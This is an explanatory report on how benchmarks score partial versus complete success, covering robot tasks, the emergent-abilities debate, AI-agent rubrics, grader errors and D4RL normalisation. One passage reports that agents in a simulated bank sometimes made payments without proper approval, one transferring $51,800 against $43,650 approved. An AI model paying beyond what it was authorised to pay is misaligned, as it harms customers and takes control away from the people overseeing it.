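*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports the Q-score and the number of full successes for a robot system on ten instances of each task. The last column below follows from the formula.

| Task | Q-score | Full successes | Average credit of failed episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook a frozen pie | 0.70 | 7 of 10 | 0 |
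| Tidy the bathroom | 0.70 | 2 of 10 | 0.63 |
| Store food | 0.84 | 1 of 10 | 0.82 |
| Assemble gift baskets | 0.65 | 0 of 10 | 0.65 |

The pie and bathroom tasks have the same Q-score. In the pie task, the robot's seven successes account for the whole score, so it earned no partial credit in the other three attempts. In the bathroom task, it usually met more than half of the conditions but not all of them.

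Such large gaps are not typical of the best-scoring tasks. Of the 34 tasks with a Q-score of at least 0.8, five had a success rate of 40% or less. Over all 100 tasks, the system had a Q-score of 0.641 and a success rate of 45.4%, so its failed episodes met about a third of the conditions on average.

### When the two scores disagree about which policy is better

Suppose one kitchen policy always completes three subtasks and never the fourth. Another completes all four in 60% of episodes and none in the rest.

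| Policy | Partial credit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always three of four | 75 | 0% |
| All four in 60% of episodes, otherwise none | 60 | 60% |

The first policy wins by 15 points on partial credit, while the second wins by 60 points on full success. To be sure from partial credit alone that policy A succeeds more often than policy B, we need the lowest success rate that fits A's score to be above the highest that fits B's:

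k·m_A − (k − 1) > m_B.

A Kitchen score of 90 means that at least 60% of runs completed all four subtasks, which is enough to beat a score of 55 on this test. A score of 75 is possible without any run completing all four, so it is not enough to beat any score.

Giving the last subtask more weight makes a reversal less likely. *OGPO* (2026) describes a modified Kitchen reward that gives 1 for each earlier subtask and 3 for the final one. Counting only these bonuses, the policy that always stops at three earns 3 and the other averages 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, so the policy with the higher success rate now also scores higher. Any bonus above 2 for the final subtask would have this effect in this example.

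Reversals also occur in competition results, although some of them may be due to chance. The 2025 results in BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* include these two teams:

| Team | Q-score, public tests | Success rate, public tests | Q-score, held-out tests | Success rate, held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective | 0.261 | 11.2% | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| SimpleAI Robot | 0.194 | 14.0% | 0.159 | 10.8% |

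SimpleAI Robot had more full successes on the public tests, but the difference was only 14 episodes out of 500. If the episodes were independent, that is about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be luck. On the held-out tests, Robot Learning Collective led on both measures. (Comet, another team, also had a higher public success rate than the winner, but He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, note that its public evaluation was incomplete.)

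The self-reported 2026 results in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* include a larger reversal. A team called Multi had a higher Q-score than a team called VERA (0.430 versus 0.400) but a lower success rate (19.8% versus 25.0%), though the teams may not have used identical procedures. In the official 2026 results, the top six teams rank in the same order on both measures, from 0.683 and 48.2% down to 0.484 and 28.9%. The two scores often agree, particularly when the systems are far apart, but the scoring doesn't guarantee it.

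### Independent subtasks

To predict a success rate from partial credit, we must assume something about how failures are related. The simplest assumption is that the robot completes each of the k subtasks with the same probability p, whatever happens with the others. Its expected partial score is then p, and its success rate is p^k.

| p | 4 subtasks | 10 subtasks | 50 subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
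| 0.8 | 41% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 81% | 60% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 90% | 61% |

All the entries in a row have the same partial score. A robot that completes 90% of its subtasks finishes about two-thirds of the short tasks but only one in 200 of the long ones. To finish half of the 50-subtask tasks, it would need to complete 98.6% of its subtasks.

If some subtasks are harder than others, the success rate is lower for the same partial score. With probabilities of 1, 1, 1 and 0.6, the average is still 0.9, but the robot succeeds 60% of the time instead of 66%. Sixty percent is the lowest success rate possible with a partial score of 90.

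### Subtasks in a chain

In many tasks, a failure prevents everything that comes after it. A robot that cannot open the cabinet cannot put the plates inside. Suppose it completes each subtask it reaches with probability q, and the episode ends at its first failure. It completes at least j subtasks with probability q^j, so its average partial credit is

(q + q² + … + q^k) / k.

The success rate is still q^k. With q = 0.9 and k = 4, the robot succeeds 66% of the time, but its partial score is 77 instead of 90 because a failed subtask prevents it from attempting later ones. With k = 50, the partial score is 18.

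The same partial score implies a higher rate of full success when the subtasks form a chain than when they are independent. A score of 90 on a four-part task corresponds to a success rate of 66% if the subtasks are independent and 84% if they form a chain with constant q. Both figures are within the limits of 60% and 90%.

*Chain-of-Thought Predictive Control* (2023) reports measurements that we can compare with these predictions. It uses a stricter version of Franka Kitchen. The robot must complete four subtasks in a requested order, and the episode ends if it performs a subtask outside those four. The table shows the results for four methods alongside the predictions. For the chained prediction, q is set so that the predicted average equals the measured one.

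| Average subtasks completed | Predicted success, independent | Predicted success, chained | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 3% | 20% | 6.7% |
| 1.7 | 3% | 22% | 6.7% |
| 1.8 | 4% | 25% | 14.4% |
| 2.1 | 8% | 33% | 25.6% |

Every measured rate of full success is higher than independence predicts and lower than a chain with constant q predicts. One possible explanation is that the later subtasks were harder than the earlier ones, so q fell during the episode. The second and third rows also show how little the average can reveal about full success, since an average higher by a tenth of a subtask goes with more than twice the success rate.

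### Why independence fails

A difficult episode tends to make several subtasks harder at once. Suppose that in half of the episodes the objects are easy to reach and the robot completes every subtask, while in the other half it completes each with probability 0.8. The average is still 0.9. With four subtasks, the success rate is (1 + 0.41) / 2 = 70%, close to the 66% we would predict by assuming that subtasks succeed independently. With 50 subtasks, it is 50% instead of 0.5%, so a prediction for a long task can be wrong by a factor of 100 even when the average is exactly right.

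Retries also raise the rate of full success. If the robot notices each failure and gets one more independent try at that subtask, its chance of completing a subtask rises from 90% to 99%, and its success rate on a four-part task rises from 66% to 96%. The system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* allows up to three physical retries after it detects a problem.

A time limit can have the opposite effect. If the robot spends too long on the kettle, it may have no time left for the light switch, so completing one subtask makes it less likely to complete another. The success rate can then be lower than p^k.

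A robot can complete one subtask in a way that makes the next one harder, so testing each skill on its own does not solve the problem. The robot might put a box on the right shelf but leave its base where the arm cannot reach the door. He and colleagues cite a study of robot skills on BEHAVIOR in which completing one skill did not always leave the robot ready for the next. Multiplying success rates measured from well-prepared starting positions would miss such failures.

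*Mind2Act World* (2026), a benchmark for robots that have to combine reasoning with physical action, tests the two abilities separately, multiplies the success rates, and compares the product with the success rate on tasks that need both. If the separate rates were 80% and 70%, for example, the expected combined rate would be 56%, assuming the two abilities are independent. A much lower rate on the combined tasks would suggest trouble in combining the abilities, although those tasks could also be harder.

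### The dispute over emergent abilities

The formula p^k was also central to a dispute about language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks, including multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models scored near chance and larger ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't. Such jumps would make it hard to predict what the next model can do.

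Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the choice of score. Suppose an answer has five tokens, each correct with probability p, and only an exact match counts.

| Probability that a token is correct | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of correct tokens | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
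| Exact matches | 3% | 8% | 17% | 33% | 59% |

The model's per-token accuracy, p, rises by the same amount at each step, but most of the gain in exact matches comes at the end. With 20 tokens, exact matches would still be at 1% when p = 0.8, which a small test would probably record as zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the arithmetic answers of models from the GPT-3 family by counting the tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct each answer. On this measure, the models improved smoothly with size. Testing on more questions showed that even the smaller models' exact-match accuracy was above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under two scores, exact match and a multiple-choice grade. The researchers also created apparent jumps in the performance of image models by changing the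 score.

Wei and colleagues had raised part of this explanation themselves in 2022. They accepted that exact matching can hide gradual progress, but thought the explanation was incomplete because they also saw jumps on classification tasks, which do not require long answers. In a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei added that only the right answer to a sum such as 15 + 23 is useful, and that any partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary.

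Later work supports both sides to some extent. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) kept sampling answers until one passed, which let them measure success rates too small for an ordinary test to detect. They found that small models improved steadily over a long period when an ordinary test would have shown zero. This supports the view that some jumps come from coarse measurement.

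Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found performance thresholds that the p^k calculation cannot explain. They compared models by their pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of its training text. On some benchmarks, performance stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain level, even with continuous scores that use the probability the model gives to each option.

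Schaeffer and colleagues were right that an all-or-nothing score can make steady progress look sudden. Their argument does not establish that every jump has this cause, or that a smoother score measures the ability in question. A model can get more digits right by learning what answers usually look like, without learning to multiply. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' coding experiments, a program with an unsuitable method could pass 84% of the tests. If a user needs the exact answer, the rise from 3% to 59% makes the model more useful, regardless of how the smoother score changed.

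### Measuring progress and readiness

Partial credit is most useful for finding out what to improve. The robot that stored food successfully once in ten attempts never succeeded at making a pizza, so the two tasks look almost equally bad on full success. But the robot met 84% of the conditions for storing food and none of those for the pizza. Its developers therefore need to find out what goes wrong near the end of storing food and why the robot achieves nothing when making a pizza.

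Partial credit can also distinguish between weak systems that rarely or never succeed. The BEHAVIOR Challenge organisers give this as a reason for ranking by Q-score, which they consider smoother and more reliable than a success rate. The argument is reasonable for systems that complete only one task in ten, but less convincing as the leading teams' success rates approach 50%, because full success now distinguishes between them well too.

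How a benchmark counts partial progress affects what it can diagnose. *PAIR* (2026), which tests household robots in a simulated smart home, reports three numbers: full success, the share of subtasks completed at any point and in any order, and the share completed before the first one the robot misses. If a robot completes the first, third and fourth of four subtasks, it scores 0%, 75% and 25%. The 75% shows how much the robot can do, and the 25% shows how early it first failed.

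Some papers report the whole distribution of completed subtasks for the kitchen. *Imitation Learning Policy based on Multi-Step Consistent Integration Shortcut Model* (2025) gives four rates, p1 to p4, for completing at least one, two, three and four subtasks. One method it tests has rates of 100%, 99%, 98% and 94%. The partial score is their average, 97.75%, and the success rate is p4, 94%. A partial score of 97.75% is consistent with any success rate from 91% to 97.75%.

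The success rate is the more relevant number for judging whether a robot is ready to work without supervision. An unfinished task may have little value, or may be worse than an untouched one if the robot turns on a burner and then fails to put the kettle on it. When a person is available to help, the better policy depends on whether it matters more to reduce the amount of work left or how often someone has to come. The policy that always completes three of four subtasks leaves less work, with one subtask remaining in every episode, compared with an average of 1.6 for the policy that succeeds 60% of the time. But the second policy needs help in only 40% of episodes, so it is better if the priority is to call someone less often.

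A success rate is also imprecise when it comes from few episodes. The system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* completed eleven tasks in all ten attempts, including cooking hot dogs and installing a modem. By the 95% Wilson interval, which *Mind2Act World* uses to show uncertainty in its success rates, ten successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 72% to 100% on each task.

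## How do benchmarks for AI agents score unfinished work?

In the benchmarks of 2025 and 2026, an AI agent is usually a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, use websites or edit files. Its tasks are more like office work than mazes, and one test is rarely enough to show whether a task is finished. After each attempt, a program or a second language model (a judge) goes through a list of checks, and the designers have to choose a rule for combining the results into one number.

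*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) draws tasks from 18 benchmarks and lists their scoring rules. Eleven of the benchmarks define what counts as a pass, and the other seven report only a graded score. Most designs that use several checks are versions of four rules. These rules can give very different scores to an attempt that passes nine out of ten checks.

- All checks must pass: the attempt scores 0. AppWorld, in which agents operate simulated apps, works this way.
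- Share of checks passed: it scores 90%. ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild a program from scratch, reports the share of hidden tests passed, and separately counts a task as resolved if every test passes.
- Weighted rubric: the score depends on the weight of the failed check. PaperBench uses one to grade attempts to replicate AI research.
- Tree with critical items: the attempt scores 0 if the failed check is critical, and may keep partial credit if it is not. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of 130 web-research tasks, uses this design.

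### One rubric tree under two rules

A rubric tree splits a task into parts, and the parts into yes-or-no checks. In *Mind2Web 2* the average tree has 50 nodes and the largest has 603. Scores pass upwards from the checks, and each parent combines the scores of its children:

- If any critical child scores below 1, the parent scores 0.
- Otherwise, the parent's score is the average of its non-critical children, or 1 if it has none.

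The effect of a failed critical check depends on its place in the tree. One task asks for five pieces of furniture within a budget. Each piece is non-critical, so an agent that finds four suitable pieces can score 0.8. Each piece's own requirements are critical, so a wardrobe that misses one of them scores 0. If the budget is a critical item at the top of the tree, overspending reduces the whole score to 0.

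Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-EVAL*, adapted the design for 120 PowerPoint tasks. They found that the original rule often gave 0 to attempts that had made real progress. When a parent has both kinds of children, their version gives it

max(0, average of critical children − 0.3 × (1 − average of non-critical children)).

Suppose an agent has to add a slide with a sales chart. The critical checks are that the new slide is in the right place and that the chart shows the right figures. The non-critical checks are that the chart uses the presentation's colours and that the other slides are unchanged.

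| Attempt | Critical checks passed | Non-critical checks passed | Share of all checks | Zero if a critical check fails | Gandhi and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong figures, everything else right | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 75 | 0 | 50 |
| Right chart, wrong colours, another slide damaged | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 50 | 0 | 70 |
| Right chart, wrong colours | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 75 | 50 | 85 |
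| Everything right | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Both tree rules give 100 only when every check passes, so they always produce the same success rate. But they can rank agents differently by average score. An agent that always gets the figures wrong but everything else right averages 0 under the original rule and 50 under the new one. An agent that does everything right 40% of the time and otherwise does nothing averages 40 under both.

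Whether an agent gets partial credit after missing a critical item depends on what "critical" means. *Mind2Web 2* calls an item critical if the remaining credit would be meaningless without it. Gandhi and colleagues use the word for the main parts of the job, and they give some credit for finishing half of them.

### The same trials, scored three ways

*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the scoring rule matters by rescoring attempts that agents had already made. Its collection contains 923,158 records from 30 benchmarks, but only three had results for several checks per task: HarveyAI-Lab (legal work), τ²-bench (customer support) and TheAgentCompany (office work). For each attempt on these three, the paper calculated whether all checks passed, what share passed, and whether at least half passed.

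| Benchmark | Agents | Average checks per task | All checks passed | Mean share passed | At least half passed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarveyAI-Lab | 5 | 60 | 0.17% | 29.27% | 30.28% | 0.975 |
| τ²-bench | 7 | 1.5 | 80.0% | 89.2% | 98.5% | 1.000 |
| TheAgentCompany | 18 | 3.1 | 15.1% | 34.0% | 35.2% | 0.986 |

The last column compares the ranking of agents by all-pass score with their ranking by mean share, where 1 means the same order. On HarveyAI-Lab, the two scores differ by a factor of about 170, but the rankings hardly change.

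The number of checks explains much of the difference in levels. If checks were independent, an agent would need to pass each one 98.9% of the time to have an even chance of passing all 60. Only 8.2% of the legal attempts failed overall despite passing at least 80% of their checks.

With five agents, the rank correlation is 0.975 when two agents tie under one rule and both rules otherwise rank the agents in the same order. The tie is probably in the all-pass scores, because each agent tried each of the 1,000 tasks at most once, so 0.17% is at most nine successes across all five agents.

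The agreement is also less surprising than it looks, because the five models differed widely in ability. They included GPT-5, its much smaller relative GPT-5-nano, and the older GPT-4o. Krsteski and colleagues warn that they had few agents per benchmark and that their correlations describe these runs rather than a general law.

### When the order stays the same

In the formula from the previous section, m = S + (1 − S)f, m is the average score, S is the success rate and f is the average credit for failed attempts. If f is the same for every agent and below 1, m rises whenever S rises, so the rule changes the level of the scores, but m and S rank the agents in the same order. The order of two agents can change only if the one that succeeds less often earns more credit on average when it fails.

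This happened in *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), a benchmark of 50 tasks in simulated banks. Each model attempted each task eight times. In half of the tasks, a simulated employee could supply information, approve payments or change the instructions. The table shows the results for those 25 tasks, with 200 attempts per model. The last column is calculated from the formula.

| Model | Mean reward | Full passes | Attempts with partial credit | Average credit of failed attempts |
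|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.538 | 88 | 21 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.510 | 73 | 31 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.439 | 85 | 3 | 0.02 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.426 | 73 | 13 | 0.10 |

Gemini had a higher mean reward than Sol but 12 fewer full passes. Its 31 partial attempts earned about 0.94 each, so they were nearly complete, and Sol had only three such attempts. On the other 25 tasks, Gemini also had a higher mean reward than Opus (0.513 against 0.438) but fewer full passes (77 against 84). Rupawalla found the differences between models on the employee tasks inconclusive after allowing for chance, so neither the ranking by mean reward nor the ranking by full passes is firm. But both rankings use the same attempts, so which model appears to be ahead depends only on the scoring rule.

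In *CAP*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap using a gated tree like that of *Mind2Web 2*. On 198 tasks that involve several websites, the browser agent Comet had an average score of 48% but a success rate of 6%. Another agent, Manus, had an average score of 23% and a success rate of 8%. Comet did not finish more tasks than Manus despite its much higher average score, though the difference in success is about four tasks and could be due to chance. Comet also wrote about 104,000 tokens per task, while most other agents wrote between 3,000 and 8,000. Xu and colleagues suggest that Comet got intermediate steps right but failed to combine them into a complete answer.

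Readers therefore need to know what a headline figure measures. Someone choosing among the five agents on HarveyAI-Lab would make much the same choice from either score, but someone deciding whether to hand legal work to an agent would get a very different impression from 29% than from 0.17%. The 80% on τ²-bench also doesn't show that agents are hundreds of times better at customer support than at law, because its tasks have one or two checks instead of 60. Any index that combines benchmarks with different scoring rules has the same problem.

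### Pass or fail among the best agents

When agents perform similarly, pass-or-fail scoring may fail to rank them. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) argue in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that one pass-or-fail bit per task is too coarse and hides any improvement beyond the standard for a pass. They grouped agents into tiers, each containing agents that the benchmark could not separate statistically.

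Evidence that a single pass-or-fail result is too coarse comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. The top ten agents solved between 76% and 80% of the tasks and formed a single tier. Agents next to each other in the ranking were typically 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points apart, which is one or two tasks. The tests also accepted faulty repairs. When researchers strengthened the tests, 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions failed. Correcting the scores reversed the order of 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs, but deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the order of neighbouring agents was mostly noise.

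Pass-or-fail scores can also hide changes in weak agents. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) compared runs with and without a "skill", a set of instructions for a type of task. Among the 879 pairs in which the agent failed both times, the share of checklist items it satisfied was more than 0.10 higher with the skill in 20.9% of pairs and more than 0.10 lower in 18.7%.

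Partial credit does not distinguish between agents that exceed the standard. ALE-Bench contains 40 programming contests in which better solutions earn higher scores. Its official score separates the top ten models into three tiers. Dong and colleagues rescored the same runs, counting each as a pass if it matched the median human contestant. Five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, and the top ten fell into one tier. Giving credit for partial progress towards the human score still left one tier, because nearly half of all runs had already beaten that score.

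Raising the standard to the contest winner's score separated the models released after 2025 into two tiers. But 89% of the earlier models scored zero on every task, so their scores did not distinguish them from one another.

Dong and colleagues propose a score with room above the reference. Let J be the measured quantity, such as speed, with J_base a baseline and J_ref a strong human or expert result. An attempt that fails a basic validity check scores 0. Any other attempt scores

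min(3, max(0, log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base))).

The logarithm follows from two requirements. The score should not depend on the unit of measurement, so it can use only the ratio x = J / J_base. And if one improvement multiplies speed by x and another by y, the score for both together should be the sum of their separate scores, so f(xy) = f(x) + f(y). The only continuous functions that satisfy this are multiples of log x. Dividing by log(J_ref / J_base) gives the reference a score of 1.

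Suppose an expert makes a program four times as fast.

| Agent's speedup | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail against the expert | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear score, (speedup − 1) / 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 5 | 85 |
| Log-ratio score, limited to 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The limit of 3 prevents one extreme task from dominating the average, which matters most when the expert barely improved on the baseline. In another benchmark, a single task with an expert speedup of 1.001 would have supplied a third of the total without the limit.

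The log-ratio score restored the three tiers on ALE-Bench, but it did not help on every benchmark. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass-or-fail scoring already separated the top ten into four tiers, and the log-ratio score separated them into only three. Many tasks also have no quantity to measure. Only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 compare a quantity with a threshold, and Dong and colleagues found no such tasks in samples from three other agent benchmarks. For tasks like giving legal advice or making a bank transfer, designers still have to decide how much credit partial work should get.

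### Who sets the weights?

In *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations*, Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026) test an agent that repairs faults in Kubernetes, a system for running software on groups of servers. The agent earns 0.20 for detecting a fault, 0.30 for naming its cause, 0.30 for fixing it and 0.20 for causing no further damage. An agent that causes no further damage scores 0.70 if it detects and explains the fault but leaves the system broken. It also scores 0.70 if it detects and fixes the fault but names an entirely wrong cause, although an engineer who needs the service back would prefer the second result.

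Giving every check equal weight is also a choice, because parts of a job with more checks then count for more of the score. If a rubric has ten checks on formatting and one on the legal conclusion, formatting makes up 91% of the score.

Designers increasingly leave some of these decisions to language models. Gandhi and colleagues had models draft their rubrics, then six people spent about 150 hours revising them. Xu and colleagues let a model decide which items were critical when it wrote the grading program. In a gated tree, that decision can matter more than any weight, because it determines whether an agent loses a few points for a mistake or all of them.

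Easy checks raise the total without any useful work. By the Kubernetes weights, an agent that does nothing still earns 0.20, because it causes no damage. In general, if a share e of equally weighted checks passes automatically and the agent passes a share q of the rest, it scores

e + (1 − e)q.

With e = 0.4, an agent that passes half of the real checks scores 70%. If it improves to 60% of them, its score rises only to 76%. The easy checks don't change how agents rank, but they raise the scores and shrink the gaps between them.

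Designers can detect whether a benchmark gives credit for inaction by scoring an agent that does nothing. Qin and colleagues scored four runs in which the agent did no substantial work, and all four received 0. The PowerPoint rule penalises damage to other slides, so an agent earns no credit for leaving them alone.

### Errors by automatic graders

The effect of a grading error can depend heavily on the scoring rule. In one task from OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, a check by a language model determines a fifth of the score. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's tests, this check never ran because an access key was missing, so none of the nine attempts could score above 0.8. The error lowered partial credit by at most 0.2, but it made full success impossible.

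Under an all-pass rule, each added check makes it more likely that correct work will fail because of a grading error. If a grader wrongly fails 1% of correct checks, independently of one another, flawless work passes all k checks with probability 0.99^k. This probability is 79% for 23 checks and 14% for 194, the smallest and largest numbers of checks in HarveyAI-Lab. The same errors would lower an average score by only about one percentage point. However, an all-pass rule is less likely to pass flawed work, because one correctly failed check is enough to reject the attempt.

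An error in shared software can affect many checks at once. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's grading program for ProgramBench gave every submitted file the date 1 January 1970. A Python packaging tool rejects dates before 1980, so 14 of 47 submissions failed to build and scored 0 until the researchers corrected the date and graded them again. Partial credit did not help, because a program that does not build fails every test.

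Judging partial progress can be harder than recognising complete success or failure. Gandhi and colleagues had people prepare presentations at four levels of completion and checked whether the automatic score fell in the expected range. The score was in range for all presentations with no progress and 89% of perfect ones, but for only 44% of those with some progress and 62% of those with significant progress. Many of the incorrect scores were on the wrong side of 0.5, the boundary between the two middle levels.

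Changing the judge can also change which model ranks first. On Rupawalla's tasks with a simulated employee, two language models used as judges agreed on 96.4% of items. Opus had the most full passes under both judges, but it had the highest mean reward under only one, while Gemini led by 0.005 under the other. Both judges were also among the models tested, so their scores could be biased.

A judge that reads only the record of an agent's actions may not be able to tell whether the final product works. When Qin and colleagues asked people to rate progress from such records, successful attempts averaged 8.86 out of 10 and failed ones 7.88. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the decisive evidence for an item with a plausible but wrong value, and the automatic judge still marked about 22% of those items as satisfied. The researchers therefore keep the score from the record separate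 from the benchmark's official test of the result.

### When nearly finished work is worthless or harmful

Qin and colleagues describe a task in which an agent has to publish a small Python package on a local server. One attempt got the package's name, version, import and function right, so it met four of six items and scored 0.67. But it never built an installable package or started the server, so a user could not install anything.

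Unfinished work in a bank can leave customers worse off. In one of Rupawalla's tasks, agents had to credit a customer for returned payments and collect the related fees. All four models sometimes subtracted the fees from the credit and then charged them again, which left the customer $344.20 short in 23 of the 32 attempts. In another task, all 32 attempts paid three business partners the correct total of $40,000 and would have passed a check on that total, but 15 divided the money wrongly.

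A mandatory item prevents such attempts from earning partial credit. Rupawalla examined nine tasks in which agents needed approval before paying. Of 255 attempts that made a payment, 41 violated the approval rules, and all 41 scored 0. This score does not reflect how much harm each violation did. One agent transferred $51,800 with approval for only $43,650, while five other payments were $20.47 below the approved amount. All six received the same score as an agent that makes no payment and leaves the job undone.

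A benchmark can distinguish harm from inaction only if it allows scores below zero or counts violations separately. YC-Bench, one of the 18 benchmarks in *AgentTime*, gives an agent a simulated company with $200,000 and scores the agent by the money left at the end. The score is negative if the company goes bankrupt.

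## What does the same normalised score mean in different environments?

D4RL, an offline benchmark that Fu and colleagues released in 2020 and researchers still used in 2026, reports results for mazes, kitchens, traffic and running robots on one scale. A score of 50 means that a policy's average return is halfway between the two reference scores for its environment. Depending on the environment, a policy with this score may succeed in half of its attempts, succeed every time but slowly, or have no goal to reach.

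### What stands at 0 and 100

Fu and colleagues defined a normalised score of 0 as a random policy's average return over 100 episodes. They defined a score of 100 as a trained agent's return in some domains, a hand-built controller's return in others, and an estimate of the highest possible return in the rest.

*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* lists the exact reference scores for several of these environments. We can work out others because Fu and colleagues give both raw and normalised results. In the smallest maze of Maze2D, where a ball has to roll to a target, raw returns of 29.0 and 110.4 correspond to normalised scores of 3.8 and 62.7. Each point therefore equals about 1.38 units of return, so a score of 0 corresponds to a return of about 24 and a score of 100 to about 162.

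| Environment | What stands at 100 | Raw scores at 0 and 100 | What a score of 50 means |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (a four-legged robot crosses a maze) | Highest possible score | 0 and 1 | Half of the attempts succeed |
| Franka Kitchen | Highest possible score | 0 and 4 | Two of four subtasks on average |
| CARLA (a simulated car follows a lane) | Estimate of the highest possible score | About 0 and 1,020 | A return of about 510 |
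| Maze2D, smallest maze | Hand-built controller | About 24 and 162 | A return of about 93 |
| Flow (automated vehicles on a merging road) | Hand-built controller | About 118 and 330 | A return of about 224 |
| Adroit pen (a robot hand turns a pen) | Policy trained on human demonstrations, then improved by reinforcement learning | 96.26 and 3,076.83 | A return of about 1,587 |
| HalfCheetah (a two-legged robot runs) | Agent trained with soft actor-critic (SAC) | −280.18 and 12,135 | A return of about 5,927 |

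Some reference scores are harder to reach than others. In the CARLA task, the best of the ten methods that Fu and colleagues tested scored 31.8, so a score of 50 would have been far better than any of their results. In HalfCheetah, SAC scores 100 because its own return is the reference. In AntMaze, where the reference is the highest possible score, SAC scored 0 on all six tasks.

Complete failure doesn't always score 0. An ant that never reaches the exit scores 0, but a ball that never reaches its target in the smallest Maze2D maze scores about −17, because random movement reaches the target fairly often. In the largest maze, where random movement rarely reaches the target, the same failure scores about −3. In HalfCheetah, a policy that imitated random behaviour had a return of −17.9 but still scored 2.1, because the random reference return was lower.

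### AntMaze: the share of attempts that succeed

The score is easiest to interpret in AntMaze, because the episode ends at the goal and the score is the success rate. It doesn't show how long the successful attempts took, since an ant that arrives just before the time limit gets the same score as one that goes straight to the goal.

Researchers usually run 100 attempts per evaluation. If 50 succeed, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 40% to 60%, so a single evaluation isn't enough to distinguish a policy that scores 50 from one that scores 55.

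No AntMaze score can be above 100 or below 0, so the top of the scale has a clear meaning. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) could therefore reasonably describe their method as the first to "effectively 'solve' all AntMaze tasks". Their method isn't purely offline, because it adds recorded data to ordinary training in the environment, but its scores mean the same thing as those of offline methods.

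### The pen task: the share of time spent in the solved state

Ball and colleagues also used a sparse version of the Adroit tasks, in which the reward is 1 at each step where the task is solved and 0 otherwise. The episode doesn't end at the first success. The score is the percentage of all time steps at which the task is solved. An episode of the pen task has 100 steps.

Suppose the hand solves the task in a share S of episodes, needs T steps to do so, and then keeps the pen in place. The score is

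S × (100 − T).

Very different policies can therefore score 50.

| Share of episodes solved | Steps needed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50 |
| 62.5% | 20 | 50 |
| 83% | 40 | 50 |
| 100% | 50 | 50 |

Ball and colleagues interpret a score of 80 as solving the task within 20 steps. That is correct for a policy that always succeeds, but a policy that succeeds immediately in 80% of episodes and fails in the rest gets the same score.

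A score of 50 means that the hand reached the solved state in at least half of its episodes, because no episode can contribute more than 100 solved steps. The hand could still end every episode with the pen in the wrong position. For example, it would score 50 if it held the pen correctly for the first 50 steps of each episode and then dropped it.

Earlier studies of the sparse Adroit tasks often counted an episode as a success if the hand reached the solved state at any time step. By that measure, a policy that always solves the pen task at step 20 scores 100 instead of 80. The stricter measure rewards speed, which is useful when every method eventually succeeds, but it doesn't separate speed from reliability. On the sparse door-opening task, Ball and colleagues report 2.5 times the best earlier result. An improvement of that size, such as a rise from 32 to 80, could come from a success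 rate that rose from 32% to 80%, or from a hand that always opened the door but now needed 20% of the episode instead of 68%.

The original D4RL pen task has almost the same name as the sparse version but a different reward. With a reward of 0 or 1 per step, the maximum return for a 100-step episode is 100, yet the high reference for the original task is 3,076.83. Even the random agent's return of 96.26 on the original task would be close to perfect on the sparse one. A normalised score of 50 on one version therefore can't be compared with a 50 on the other, even if both tables label the row "pen".

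### Why Maze2D scores can pass 100

In Maze2D, a policy earns a reward of 1 for every step the ball spends near the target, and the episode continues after the ball arrives. A fast policy therefore has more time to collect reward, as in the sparse pen task. Unlike in that task, a normalised score of 100 corresponds to the return of a hand-built controller, not the maximum return.

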